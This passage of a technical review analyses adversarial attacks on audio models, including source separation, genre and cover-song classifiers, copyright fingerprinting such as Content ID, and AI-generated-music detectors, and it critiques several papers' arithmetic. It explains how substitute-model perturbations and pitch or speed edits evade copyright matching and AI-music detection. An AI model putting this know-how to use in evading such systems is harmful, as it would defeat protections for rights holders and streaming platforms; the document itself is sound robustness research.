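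In that case, the attack is not end-to-end. The clipping bound limits changes to spectrogram entries rather than audio samples, so it cannot be compared with the bounds used for instruments or recommendations. The altered spectrograms may also not correspond to any sound, as in the genre experiments before projection. Perturbing the recording itself might then do less damage, because it can only produce valid spectrograms.

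This reading also affects what the reported SNR of roughly 32 to 37 dB means. If it was measured on waveforms, the perturbation would have between 1.4 and 2.5 per cent of the music's amplitude. If it was measured on logarithmic spectrograms, it would be a poor guide to the perturbation's loudness. Hoedt and colleagues call the ratio approximate and largely set audibility aside because they mainly wanted to compare models, and that comparison does not depend on which reading is correct. A claim about real recordings would require gradients computed through the front end back to the audio samples.

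### Making a separation model fail

The attack on source separation clearly did produce audio. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Source Separation*, Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji (2020) suggested that an attacker could use it to disrupt tasks that depend on separated tracks, such as transcribing music or aligning lyrics, and that musicians could add a perturbation to their own songs to stop others from extracting and reusing the vocals.

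The attacks were on two open-source systems, Open-Unmix and Demucs, which split a song into vocals, drums, bass and everything else. Open-Unmix works on spectrograms. Demucs takes and returns raw waveforms, so both the model and an attack on it are end-to-end. The songs came from the test set of MUSDB18, which includes the separate tracks of each song, and the vocals were the target.

The attack minimises

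−‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² + λ · C(δ)

The first term rewards any change in the separated vocals. It requires only the model's own output, not the true vocals, so an attacker can use it on any finished song. The second term limits how audible the perturbation is, and λ sets its weight.

For C, Takahashi and colleagues divide the recording into short windows and add up the size of the perturbation relative to the music in each one:

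C(δ) = Σₙ ‖δₙ‖ / ‖xₙ‖

A perturbation of size 0.01 receives a penalty of 0.001 in a loud window of size 10, but 0.1 in a quiet window of size 0.1. The attack therefore puts most of its energy where the music is loud enough to cover it. The penalty takes little compute, but it ignores frequency. A high-pitched hiss during a loud bass note receives the same penalty as a low rumble of the same size, even though the bass would hide the rumble better.

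In a listening test, 12 people heard an original clip and then chose which of two further clips was identical to it. With this penalty, they were right 52.8 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With a penalty on total energy, which treats loud and quiet passages alike, they were right 75.9 per cent of the time. The two kinds of perturbation did almost equal damage to the separation, at levels of about 30 and 29 dB. Each percentage is based on 99 answers, so the first result would also fit a true rate of around 62 per cent, which would mean that listeners heard the difference about a quarter of the time.

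### How much separation quality the attack removed

The usual measure of separation quality is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), the ratio in decibels of the energy of the true vocals to the energy of the error in the output. With perturbations at about 37 dB, the attack lowered the SDR of the vocals by 5.83 dB for Demucs and 2.66 dB for Open-Unmix.

These losses are large compared with how well the systems normally work. On ten-second clips from the same songs, Takahashi and Mitsufuji (2021), in *Amicable Examples for Informed Source Separation*, measured 6.71 dB for Demucs and 6.65 dB for Open-Unmix without an attack. A loss of 5.83 dB would leave Demucs with about 1 dB, meaning the errors would have almost as much energy as the vocals.

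As a control, Takahashi and colleagues added the same perturbations directly to the separated vocals, and the SDR fell by at most 0.04 dB. Nearly all the damage therefore came from the models' response to the noise, rather than from the noise itself.

Under attack, the vocals became quieter or other instruments leaked into them, but the models did not produce new artificial noise, although the objective would have rewarded it. Systems like Open-Unmix estimate how much of each part of the spectrogram belongs to the vocals, so these errors are to be expected. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Demucs has learned a similar strategy internally. An attack on the vocals also reduced Demucs's SDR by 3.19 dB for the "everything else" track and 1.30 dB for drums, but hardly affected the bass, which shares fewer frequencies with the voice.

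Takahashi and colleagues used Open-Unmix to compare the two ways of attacking a model with a spectrogram front end. They computed one set of perturbations on the spectrogram and converted them to audio with the Griffin–Lim algorithm, and computed another set directly on the waveform. At almost the same perturbation level, the spectrogram attack caused a slightly larger loss (2.66 dB versus 2.50 dB), but the waveform attack made more of the other instruments leak into the vocals, so neither method had a clear advantage.

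The fast gradient sign method reduced the SDR by only about 0.4 dB, however loud the perturbation was. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that it is not very effective for this task, but the objective suggests another explanation. The method follows the gradient of the squared change in the output, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖². With J for the matrix of slopes of the model's output, this gradient is

2Jᵀ( f(x + δ) − f(x) )

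When δ is zero, at the original recording, the two outputs are identical and the gradient vanishes, so a one-step attack that starts there has no direction to follow. The paper doesn't describe a random start for this method, so the starting point may have caused the poor result.

### Choosing an error that listeners would notice

Squared error is convenient for an attacker but can be misleading when the output is a sound. If a model delayed a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond, the output would be the exact inverse of the reference. The error would then have four times the tone's energy, although a listener would hear no difference.

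Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, rejected squared error for this reason when they attacked four models that remove background noise from speech. Their attacks often achieved a large squared error just by making a model leave the noise in, while the words remained clear. When they instead targeted a formula that estimates how intelligible speech is, perturbations that experts generally could not hear made the output unintelligible. A small transcription test confirmed this loss of intelligibility for three of the models. The fourth was partly protected by a form of gradient masking, in which its gradients became too large to be useful.

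A better error measure does not fully remove the problem. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried optimizing the ratings of neural networks that judge speech quality, but the attack produced noise that fooled the rating network. When they targeted a particular sentence, the attack could score as successful even though listeners did not hear that sentence. In the music experiments, the leaking instruments are good evidence of real damage, but the listening test covered only the perturbed songs, not the separated vocals.

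Success also depends on how loud a perturbation the evaluator accepts. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, report attack success and perturbation loudness separately. They tried to make a noise removal model output a different sentence, then divided the number of wrong, missing and extra words by the length of the attacker's sentence. For one model, this error rate fell as the perturbation got louder, from 1.17 at an SNR of 32 dB to 0.45 at 21 dB and 0.20 at 13 dB, so the attack could look like a failure or a success depending on the level chosen. Hoedt and colleagues report only one setting for the emotion models, so their results do not show how quickly the errors grow with the size of the perturbation.

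Makarov and colleagues also attacked a diffusion model, which builds its output step by step from random noise. This model was harder to steer. With no limit on the perturbation, the error rate was 0.47, compared with 0.02 for the first model. Part of the difficulty came from the randomness of the noise, since the error rate fell to 0.27 when the researchers fixed the noise in advance. Averaging gradients over many random draws might give an attacker some of the same benefit without knowing the noise.

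### Perturbations rarely carried over between models

Musicians who want to protect their songs need an attack that works on systems they have never seen. Takahashi and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations on one model and applying another model to the perturbed audio. The models included TasNet, which also takes waveforms as input, and a version of Demucs trained on additional songs. All perturbations were at about 37 dB.

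| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | Loss of SDR for vocals |
|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Demucs | 5.83 dB |
| Demucs | Demucs with additional training songs | 1.20 dB |
| Demucs | TasNet | 0.52 dB |
| Demucs | Open-Unmix | 0.19 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Open-Unmix | 2.66 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Demucs | 0.33 dB |

Perturbations made for one model had little effect on others. Even on a version of Demucs with the same architecture, they reduced separation quality only about a fifth as much as on the original. Between Demucs and Open-Unmix, the reduction was at most 0.33 dB, far too little to prevent vocal extraction. Schwarzer and colleagues likewise found that perturbations for one speech model did not work on others.

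Each of these attacks targeted a single model. In their 2021 paper, Takahashi and Mitsufuji computed perturbations on several models at once. They also reversed the goal, using perturbations to bring the output closer to the true tracks. This requires the separate tracks, which a producer has while mixing a song. Such a perturbation raised the average SDR over the four tracks from 5.24 to 7.21 dB for a version of Open-Unmix, but barely changed the results of Demucs.

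A single perturbation optimized on both systems improved both, by 1.63 dB for Open-Unmix and 2.09 dB for Demucs. After the sign of the Demucs term in the objective was flipped, the new perturbation still improved Open-Unmix by 1.62 dB but reduced the SDR of Demucs by 6.21 dB, at a level of about 29 dB. One quiet signal can therefore affect both systems, despite the weak transfer in the earlier tests. However, the attacker needs gradients from both, and the experiment does not show that such a perturbation would work on a third system.

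The helpful perturbations were also hard to hear. Forty audio engineers tried to tell the perturbed audio from the originals at about 28 dB and were right 51 per cent of the time. After conversion to MP3 at 128 kilobits per second, the perturbations still improved the SDR by 1.57 dB on average. Takahashi and Mitsufuji did not report the same test for harmful perturbations, which would have to survive conversion to protect songs released as MP3 files.

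## Genre and cover song identification: regenerating passages instead of adding noise

Most of the attacks described so far spread a faint signal over the whole recording. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead replaced a few short passages with newly generated music that fits its surroundings, a technique called inpainting. They tested their Music Adversarial Inpainting Attack (MAIA) on a genre classifier and a system that recognises cover songs. They report that MAIA changed more outputs than two standard attacks and that its altered recordings sounded closer to the originals. However, their published formulas and figures contradict each other in several places, so only some of these claims hold up.

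### Finding other versions of a song

Cover song identification means searching a catalogue for other recordings of the same musical work. A cover may have a different key, tempo and instruments, or an introduction that no other version has. Online platforms use it to protect copyright.

*CoverHunter* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that MAIA targeted. The system first computes a spectrogram whose frequency bands follow musical pitch, so a change of key shifts the whole pattern up or down. A network then turns each 45-second chunk of a song into an embedding of 128 or 256 numbers. The system compares two songs by their most similar pair of chunks.

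The output is a ranked list, so researchers score it with average precision:

AP = (1/R) · Σᵢ i / rᵢ

R is the number of other versions in the catalogue, and rᵢ is the position of the i-th one in the list. If a song has three other versions at positions 1, 3 and 6, the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. If an attack pushes them down to positions 2, 5 and 12, the score falls to 0.38. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over all queries, and a perfect system scores 1.

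On the test set of SHS100K, a large collection of covers, CoverHunter scored 0.858 with the smaller embedding and 0.875 with the larger one. *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild* (Hachmeier, Araz and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems can do notably worse on amateur covers and noisy live recordings, so they make many mistakes even without an attacker.

### The white-box attack step by step

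The attack begins by looking for the passages that matter most to the model's answer, with a method that *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced for images. A late layer of a convolutional network holds a stack of small maps, or channels, and each one shows where in time and frequency some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score ŷ of a class depends on each channel Fₖ, averaged over the Z positions in the map. It then uses these averages as weights:

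αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂ŷ / ∂Fₖ(t, f)

M(t, f) = max( 0, Σₖ αₖ · Fₖ(t, f) )

High values of M mark the regions that raised the score. The attack scales this coarse map up to the size of the spectrogram and selects the regions with the highest values. The mask m is 1 in these regions, which the attack will replace, and 0 elsewhere.

A generative model called GACELA then fills these passages. Marafioti, Majdak and colleagues (2020) built it to repair gaps of about 0.4 to 1.5 seconds in music. Its generator takes a few seconds of music from either side of the gap and 128 random numbers, and produces a spectrogram, which is then converted to sound. Different random numbers give different fillings, such as another chord sequence or louder notes.

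Next, the attack alters the filled passages with a gradient step. With x′ for the current version of the recording, Liu and colleagues print the loss and the update as

L = λ₁ · L_rec(x′, x) + λ₂ · ℓ( f(x′), y )

x′ ← x′ − α · sign( m · ∇L )

L_rec penalises differences from the original, ℓ is the cross-entropy for the correct answer y, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. After the gradient step, the generator runs again over the altered passages to make them sound like music. The attack repeats these two steps up to ten times. Kereliuk and colleagues alternated between two similar steps in 2015, but their second step only made sure that the altered spectrogram matched some sound, whereas this one is meant to produce plausible music.

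On their demonstration page, Liu and colleagues show a 30-second blues clip in which the attack replaced three passages totalling 1.2 seconds. The classifier labelled the original clip as blues with 89 per cent confidence and the altered clip as jazz with 67 per cent confidence.

A black-box version silences stretches of the music one at a time to find the important passages, then searches for random generator inputs that change the model's output, using at most 1,000 queries.

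### Plausibility as the limit

A clipping bound makes little sense for a regenerated passage, whose samples may differ completely from the old ones. Suppose the blues clip is equally loud throughout, and its new passages are as loud as the old ones but unrelated to them sample by sample. The difference then has twice the energy of the replaced music, or 8 per cent of the clip's total energy, so the SNR is 11 dB. Noise at that level would be obvious throughout the clip, but a listener who doesn't know the song might not notice a well-made replacement.

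Work on speech has used the same freedom. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes generated music that misleads speech translation systems, and notes that the music's amplitude needs no limit. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) applies a related idea to the internal representation of a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound.

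MAIA is limited by whether the new passage sounds as if it belongs, and passages generated by GACELA often do not. Marafioti and colleagues asked eight listeners to search clips for faults. The listeners reported a fault in 84.7 per cent of the clips with a filled gap and in 15.6 per cent of the untouched ones. On average, they found the fillings no worse than mildly disturbing.

Regeneration can also change the correct answer. A new melody or chord removes part of what makes a recording a version of a particular song. Replacing 1.2 seconds hardly matters, but the more music an attack replaces, the harder it is to call the model's new answer a mistake. Evaluators therefore need to limit how much of the recording may change. Liu and colleagues select the highest-scoring part of the Grad-CAM map but do not state what percentage they select.

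### The reported results

The genre model comes from Hung, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Resource Music Genre Classification with Cross-Modal Neural Model Reprogramming*. They froze the weights of an existing transformer trained on images and general sounds, then trained a small network that adds a correction just before the final classifier. The idea grew out of adversarial attacks, since a learned signal that can make a fixed model fail can also make it perform a new task. The model's accuracy on the 290 test clips of the cleaned GTZAN split averaged 0.828 over five training runs.

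Liu and colleagues compared MAIA with projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack. A hundred participants rated the attacked recordings from 1 (highly noticeable change) to 5 (no perceivable difference). The Fréchet audio distance compares the original and attacked recordings using features from a neural network, and the log-spectral distance compares their spectra frame by frame. On both distances, lower values mean a smaller change.

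| Task | Attack | Success rate | mAP or accuracy after attack | Fréchet audio distance | Log-spectral distance | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover songs | Projected gradient descent | 82.1% | 0.619 | 12.64 | 2.10 | 3.1 |
| Cover songs | Carlini–Wagner | 88.5% | 0.560 | 12.11 | 1.94 | 3.4 |
| Cover songs | MAIA | 92.8% | 0.488 | 11.25 | 1.58 | 4.0 |
| Genre | Projected gradient descent | 84.6% | 0.551 | 15.32 | 2.20 | 3.2 |
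| Genre | Carlini–Wagner | 89.1% | 0.512 | 14.90 | 2.21 | 3.3 |
| Genre | MAIA | 93.5% | 0.466 | 13.85 | 1.94 | 3.8 |

MAIA has the best value in every column. The two distances are averages over the whole recording, so they favour MAIA to some extent because it leaves most of the recording unchanged.

There are also doubts about the scores without an attack, 0.845 for cover songs and 0.828 for genre. CoverHunter's published score of 0.845 is for Da-TACOS, not SHS100K. The two collections may have been mixed up, but the SHS100K score could also have changed because many of its recordings have disappeared from YouTube. Hachmeier and colleagues could retrieve only about 81 per cent of the collection.

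The genre figure is identical to the average that Hung and colleagues published. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025), a second report from Liu's group, attributes the figure to a different type of network, so it may have been copied rather than newly measured. The accuracy of 0.512 after the Carlini–Wagner attack also does not fit a single run on the 290 test clips, since 148 correct answers would give 0.510 and 149 would give 0.514. Liu and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used other clips. If they used other clips, the scores before and after the attack might not be comparable.

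### A loss that rewards the correct answer

The printed loss has the wrong sign for an untargeted attack. The cross-entropy is 0.22 when the model assigns the correct genre a probability of 0.8, and 0.92 when it assigns 0.4, so minimising it would raise the probability of the correct genre. Minimising the other term also favours the correct genre, because it moves the passage closer to the original.

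This is probably only a misprint. Liu and colleagues write that the loss should drive the prediction away from y, and their black-box version selects the candidates with the highest attack loss. Changing the plus sign before λ₂ to a minus would correct the formula.

A more serious problem is that the formula for the refilling step gives the generator both the altered passage and its surroundings, while the generator that Marafioti and colleagues published takes only the surroundings and the random numbers. If Liu and colleagues used it unchanged, each refilling would erase the gradient step before it, and the attack would amount to trying several random fillings. They do not explain how they adapted the generator. One workable design would be to compute gradients with respect to the 128 random numbers and adjust those instead of the audio.

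It is also unclear how the method applies to cover songs. Grad-CAM needs a class score and the attack loss needs a correct label, but CoverHunter ranks songs by the distance between embeddings. Liu and colleagues do not say what they used in place of a class. For Grad-CAM, they name the network layer that the documentation for PyPI's *grad cam* library suggests for Swin Transformers. According to the papers that introduced them, neither CoverHunter nor the genre model is a Swin Transformer.

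### Success rates that contradict the accuracy

Liu and colleagues define the success rate as the share of test samples that the model misclassifies after the attack. Accuracy after the attack should therefore equal 1 minus the success rate, but the genre results are far from this.

| Attack on the genre model | Success rate | Accuracy this implies | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 84.6% | 0.154 | 0.551 |
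| Carlini–Wagner | 89.1% | 0.109 | 0.512 |
| MAIA | 93.5% | 0.065 | 0.466 |

The contradiction remains under other common definitions of success rate. If the rate covers only clips that the model classified correctly before the attack, MAIA should leave an accuracy of 0.828 × 0.065 = 0.054. If any change of label counts as a success, accuracy could be at most 0.065 + 0.172 = 0.237. Reaching that limit would require all 6.5 per cent of clips with unchanged labels to be correct, and all 17.2 per cent that the model had mislabelled before the attack to switch to the right genre.

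For each of the three attacks, the success rate and the reported accuracy add up to about 1.40 instead of 1, so a single typing error cannot explain the contradiction either. The two columns probably measure different things. For example, the genre model splits each 30-second clip into three ten-second pieces, so one column might count clips with at least one wrong piece while the other gives the share of correct pieces. If the accuracy column is right and refers to whole clips, MAIA changed the answer for about 44 per cent of the clips that the model had classified correctly, assuming it corrected none of the others.

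MAIA's success rates also differ between the article's text and its table. The text gives 93.5 per cent for cover songs and 94.5 per cent for genre, while the table gives 92.8 and 93.5 per cent. The demonstration page has the same figure for cover songs as the table.

The cover song results do not contain the same contradiction, because mean average precision is not the share of correct answers. Suppose an attack succeeds when the first song in the list is wrong. In the copy of SHS100K that Hachmeier and colleagues used, a typical work has 12 versions, so each query has 11 others to find. If those 11 occupy positions 2 to 12, the first result is wrong but the average precision is still 0.81. A success rate of 92.8 per cent and a mean average precision of 0.488 can therefore both be true, although readers have to guess what "misclassified" means for a ranked list.

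### Ten iterations are too few for a fair comparison

Liu and colleagues limited all white-box attacks to ten iterations. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on images for 10,000 iterations at each of 20 values of the constant c. When *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) used the attack on handwritten digits, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell quickly only after 10 to 20 iterations. On the instrument classifier, the attack took a median of 51 to 66 iterations to succeed.

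*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends doubling the number of iterations to check whether an attack still improves, and argues that hardly any real attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Running only ten iterations also limits MAIA, but MAIA starts with an advantage because its first filling replaces whole passages before the iterations begin.

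The ten-step limit may also have hurt the sound quality of the standard attacks, because an attack with so few steps needs large ones to change many answers, and larger steps leave louder noise. Listeners rated the two standard attacks between 3.1 and 3.4, so they evidently heard changes. Prinz and colleagues judged the Carlini–Wagner perturbations on instruments to be mostly inaudible or like faint hiss, although they used different recordings and models.

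Liu and colleagues do not state a clipping bound, step size or SNR for the two standard attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting distortion instead of success rate when an attack has no size limit. The success rates of 82.1 and 88.5 per cent in the table therefore reflect the chosen settings as much as the attacks.

The comparison also tests two ideas at once, choosing the most important passages and regenerating them. Changing a very small part of the input may be enough without a generator. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) reports that very narrow changes in frequency can alter the output of audio classifiers, and its tests include genre models on GTZAN. Running projected gradient descent only on the passages that Grad-CAM selects would show how much the generator contributes.

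### Which conclusions survive

Both models are probably vulnerable to an attacker with access to their gradients. All three attacks lowered the genre model's accuracy, by 28 to 36 percentage points, and reduced the mean average precision for cover songs. This conclusion does not depend on the disputed success rates, which suggest a larger effect, but it assumes that the scores before and after the attacks come from the same recordings.

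MAIA ranked first, but it was compared only with ten-iteration versions of the other attacks with unknown settings. The faulty arithmetic does not affect the listener ratings, which suggest that regenerated passages were less noticeable than the noise in this experiment, but do not show that regeneration sounds better than a well-tuned noise attack. It is also unclear whether MAIA's gradient step contributed anything, because Liu and colleagues did not report how often random fillings of the same passages change the model's output. CoverHunter would be a good model for that test because its training included added noise and spectrograms with random areas blanked out, so it should tolerate some random damage.

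## Copyright matching and detectors of AI-generated music: attacks through a substitute model

People who upload copyrighted songs without permission, or who flood streaming services with AI-generated tracks to collect royalties, have a motive to fool music models. They rarely have access to the models' gradients, because most companies keep their systems secret. But they can build or download a substitute model, compute perturbations with a white-box attack on it, and hope that these also fool the black-box target.

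### Why gradients from another model can help

Suppose an attacker perturbs a recording with the gradient signs of a substitute g, so that δ = ε · sign(∇L_g). For small δ, the loss of the target f changes by about

∇L_f · δ = ε · Σᵢ (∂L_f/∂xᵢ) · sign(∂L_g/∂xᵢ)

If the target's slopes all have roughly the same size m, and the two models' slopes share a sign at a fraction p of the n samples, this becomes

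ε · m · n · (2p − 1)

The attack is as strong as one computed on the target itself when p = 1, and the contributions cancel when p = 0.5. Ten seconds of audio at 48,000 samples per second contain 480,000 samples. If the signs agree at 51 per cent of them, the perturbation keeps 2 per cent of its full effect, which is still about 14 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. Some of the effect can therefore carry over even if the two models have very little in common.

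A target model may still be vulnerable even if a perturbation computed on a substitute fails to transfer to it, because the substitute may have been a poor match. For example, the source separation model Open-Unmix was barely affected by perturbations computed on Demucs but performed much worse under an attack that used its own gradients.

### A fingerprint rewritten as a network

Copyright matching systems reduce each upload to a compact fingerprint and look for it in a library of protected recordings. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) gave several reasons to expect such systems to be easy targets. In its threat model, the attacker uploads a file directly, so the perturbation doesn't have to remain effective after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Most uploads also match nothing in the library, and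 a false match can block a legitimate user, so operators must set the system to report only confident matches. The attacker therefore only needs to weaken the match, not make the system identify a particular wrong song.

For their substitute, they used ideas that the company behind Shazam, a song recognition app, had published in 2003. That method records where the peaks of a spectrogram lie. If φ(i) is the magnitude at position i in time and frequency, the fingerprint is

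ψ(i) = 1 if φ(i) is the largest value in its neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise

These steps involve no training, but standard neural network layers can perform them all. Convolutions compute the Fourier transform, and a pooling layer finds the local maxima. A smooth approximation of the maximum lets gradients flow back to the audio samples.

The attack removed up to 99 per cent of the fingerprint's peaks on the substitute model, with changes that the researchers judged unnoticeable. However, a peak counted as removed even if it moved by only one position, and another system might still accept it. The researchers therefore changed the objective to favour larger movements, which would be more likely to affect a differently built system. A second version of the attack also made the fingerprint more like another song's, so the perturbation sounded more like a remix than like noise.

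They tried both versions on 30-second fragments of two well-known pop songs, using the recognition service AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID. Both services identified the originals but not the altered fragments. The perturbations that evaded AudioTag were hard to notice. Content ID failed only when the perturbations were quite noticeable, though a listener would still have recognised the songs at once.

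Random noise also evaded the services, but its peak amplitude had to be about four times that of the adversarial perturbation for AudioTag and three times for Content ID. Its average level had to be about 9 dB higher for both. In theory, attacking a linear model through its own gradients would give a more than thousandfold advantage in amplitude over random noise on 30 seconds of CD-quality audio. The substitute's gradients clearly helped, but they provided only a small fraction of that advantage.

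Saadatpanah and colleagues note that none of them was an expert in audio or fingerprinting, and that their substitute model was rudimentary, whereas commercial systems probably rely on trained networks. They expected better tools to produce stronger attacks. Two songs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the services may have changed a lot since 2019.

### Later evidence on learned fingerprints

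*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested openly available methods for tracing media files to their source. Its gradient attack for audio targeted CLAP, a network whose embeddings describe how a piece sounds rather than identify a particular recording. The attack broke the match for all 60 tracks, even at the quietest setting, where the median SNR was 43 dB.

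The same files had almost no effect on three hand-designed fingerprints that identify recordings. Chromaprint still matched every track at every noise level. At the quietest setting, audfprint also matched every track, and the ISCC Audio-Code missed 3 per cent. Weak transfer is unsurprising because these methods differ so much from CLAP, and a substitute closer to them might work better. The attack did not target NMFP, a neural fingerprint built for music, which recognised 86.2 per cent of altered recordings, more than any other method in the benchmark. It is therefore still unknown how well a network of that kind withstands an attack that uses its own gradients.

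All three hand-designed methods failed even without a gradient attack. The smallest pitch shift that Kazempourradi and colleagues tried, well under a semitone, broke the match for the typical track. By contrast, only audible changes of pitch or tempo defeated CLAP.

Developers are working on this weakness. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, trained fingerprints on recordings with altered pitch, tempo, compression and filtering. *PeakNetFP* (2025) focuses on extreme time stretching, which it lists as one way people try to evade licensing. Such training may not prevent gradient attacks. Saadatpanah and colleagues had already warned that networks trained to tolerate a fixed set of distortions remain vulnerable to perturbations computed against them.

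### Traces that generators leave in the sound

Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), researchers at the streaming service Deezer, showed in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* that detecting AI-generated music can be surprisingly easy. They passed 25,000 real tracks through nine versions of the decoders that music generators use to produce sound. Each track thus had nine artificial copies with the same music and file quality, so a network could not tell them apart by genre or file format. A simple convolutional network distinguished originals from copies with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

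After random pitch shifts, the network recognised only 1 to 3 per cent of the copies made with two common neural codecs, while its accuracy on real tracks stayed above 99 per cent. Afchar and colleagues concluded that the network detected traces of particular decoders and labelled everything else "real". Further training on altered tracks restored its accuracy, but they expect that someone will always find an edit the training did not include. They left adversarial attacks to future work. *Evaluating Fake Music Detection Performance Under Audio Augmentations* (Sroka, Wężowicz and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that even light edits significantly reduced a recent detector's performance.

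A later Deezer detector measures such traces directly. Many generators expand a compact representation into a waveform, and the layers that do this leave small peaks in the spectrum at frequencies that depend only on the network's architecture. The detector averages the spectrum over time, subtracts a smooth baseline to isolate the peaks, and feeds the result to a logistic regression. Changing a track's pitch or speed moves the peaks away from the frequencies where they appeared in the regression's training data.

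### Eleven detectors under the same perturbations

Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far, testing 11 detectors, two of them commercial services, on *MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark of 361,166 tracks. The benchmark includes 19,903 human compositions, about 179,000 tracks from ten generators, collaborations between people and AI, and altered versions of AI tracks.

They computed the adversarial perturbations with projected gradient descent on M5 and RawNet2, the two networks that take raw waveforms. Each of the ten iterations used the gradient of one of these networks, chosen at random. They then ran all 11 detectors on the perturbed tracks. The table gives the percentage of AI tracks that each detector misclassified as human music.

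| Detector | Input | Unaltered | Adversarial noise | Random noise | Pitch or time change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 (source) | Waveform | 1.4 | 92.4 | 2.1 | 26.2 |
| RawNet2 (source) | Waveform | 3.8 | 88.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Spectrogram | 0.2 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 17.0 |
| ResNet18 | Spectrogram | 0.0 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| AST | Spectrogram | 0.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| ViT | Spectrogram | 0.3 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 19.9 |
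| SpecTTTra | Spectrogram | 0.5 | 10.7 | 0.9 | 16.7 |
| Deezer | Spectral peaks | 2.8 | 26.4 | 19.6 | 93.6 |
| Q-SVM | Hand-designed features | 34.7 | 41.7 | 36.4 | 31.9 |
| Ircam Amplify | Not public | 28.9 | 79.4 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| Resemble AI | Not public | 35.3 | 39.3 | 32.1 | 29.8 |

The attack clearly worked on its two source models but transferred only weakly to the five networks that take spectrograms, which missed 9 to 12 per cent of the tracks. Loudness alone would not explain a miss rate this high. Every detector missed fewer tracks with random noise than with adversarial noise, even though the random noise was at least 14 dB louder if both kinds used the same amplitude scale.

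Five quite different networks all missed about the same share of the AI tracks, which is odd. Eight of the ten generators each supplied about 11 per cent of those tracks, so the attack may have hidden nearly all of one generator's tracks and hardly any others. A breakdown by generator would show whether this happened.

The attack seems to have transferred well only to Ircam Amplify, whose miss rate rose from 28.9 per cent on unaltered tracks to 79.4 per cent, but part of that rise may have other causes. The 28.9 per cent baseline is doubtful because the service's miss rate ranged from 0 to 93.2 per cent depending on the generator, and the researchers sent it only 300 tracks for each kind of alteration. A simple loudness adjustment alone produced a miss rate of 41.9 per cent. Compared with that figure, the adversarial noise added about 37 percentage points instead of 50. The benchmark's total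 durations also imply that the adversarial clips were only about ten seconds long, while the other altered tracks averaged 38 seconds. Unless the researchers also shortened those tracks before sending them, clip length could explain part of the rise. A proper control would have been to send the same short clips without the perturbation.

A detector that labelled every track as AI-generated would also have missed none of the altered tracks, because all of them were AI-generated. When Liu, Meerza and colleagues tested the detectors on 8,672 human recordings from an unfamiliar collection, ResNet18 misclassified 72 per cent of them as AI-generated. AST misclassified only 20 per cent, which makes its low miss rate more convincing.

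None of the spectrogram networks faced an attack on its own gradients, so their 9 to 12 per cent is best read as the effect of one poorly matched pair of substitutes. Substitutes that more closely resemble their targets can do much more damage. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of synthetic singing in *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, using substitutes that, like the targets, were built on pretrained speech networks. A plain gradient attack made the targets miss 10 to 75 per cent of the fake clips they had previously caught, and the best method averaged 89 per cent.

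### When an ordinary edit does more harm

The Deezer detector missed 26.4 per cent of tracks with adversarial noise and 19.6 per cent with random noise, but 93.6 per cent after modest changes of pitch and speed, as expected of a method that relies on peaks at fixed frequencies. ConvNeXt, ViT and SpecTTTra also missed more tracks after these edits than with the transferred adversarial noise, so testing only with that noise would not have revealed their larger weakness.

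The researchers computed no adversarial perturbations against the Deezer detector, so the comparison does not show that the detector resists them. The detector mostly computes averages, subtractions and a weighted sum, so an evaluator could probably differentiate through it easily.

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, redesigned this detector to withstand changes of speed. Playing a track faster by a factor s multiplies every frequency by s. On a logarithmic scale, this becomes a simple shift:

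log(s · f) = log s + log f

The whole pattern of peaks therefore moves sideways but keeps its shape. The new detector slides one learned pattern along the frequency axis and uses the best match. The position of that match also shows how much someone changed the speed.

The researchers trained and tested separate versions for three releases of the commercial generators Suno and Udio. Their published scores imply that, when Suno v5 tracks were played at 0.7 to 1.4 times their original speed, the new detector found about 98 per cent of them and the earlier method about 60 per cent. Both had trained on speed-altered tracks. When they had trained only on unaltered tracks, the new detector found about 58 per cent and the earlier one less than 1 per cent.

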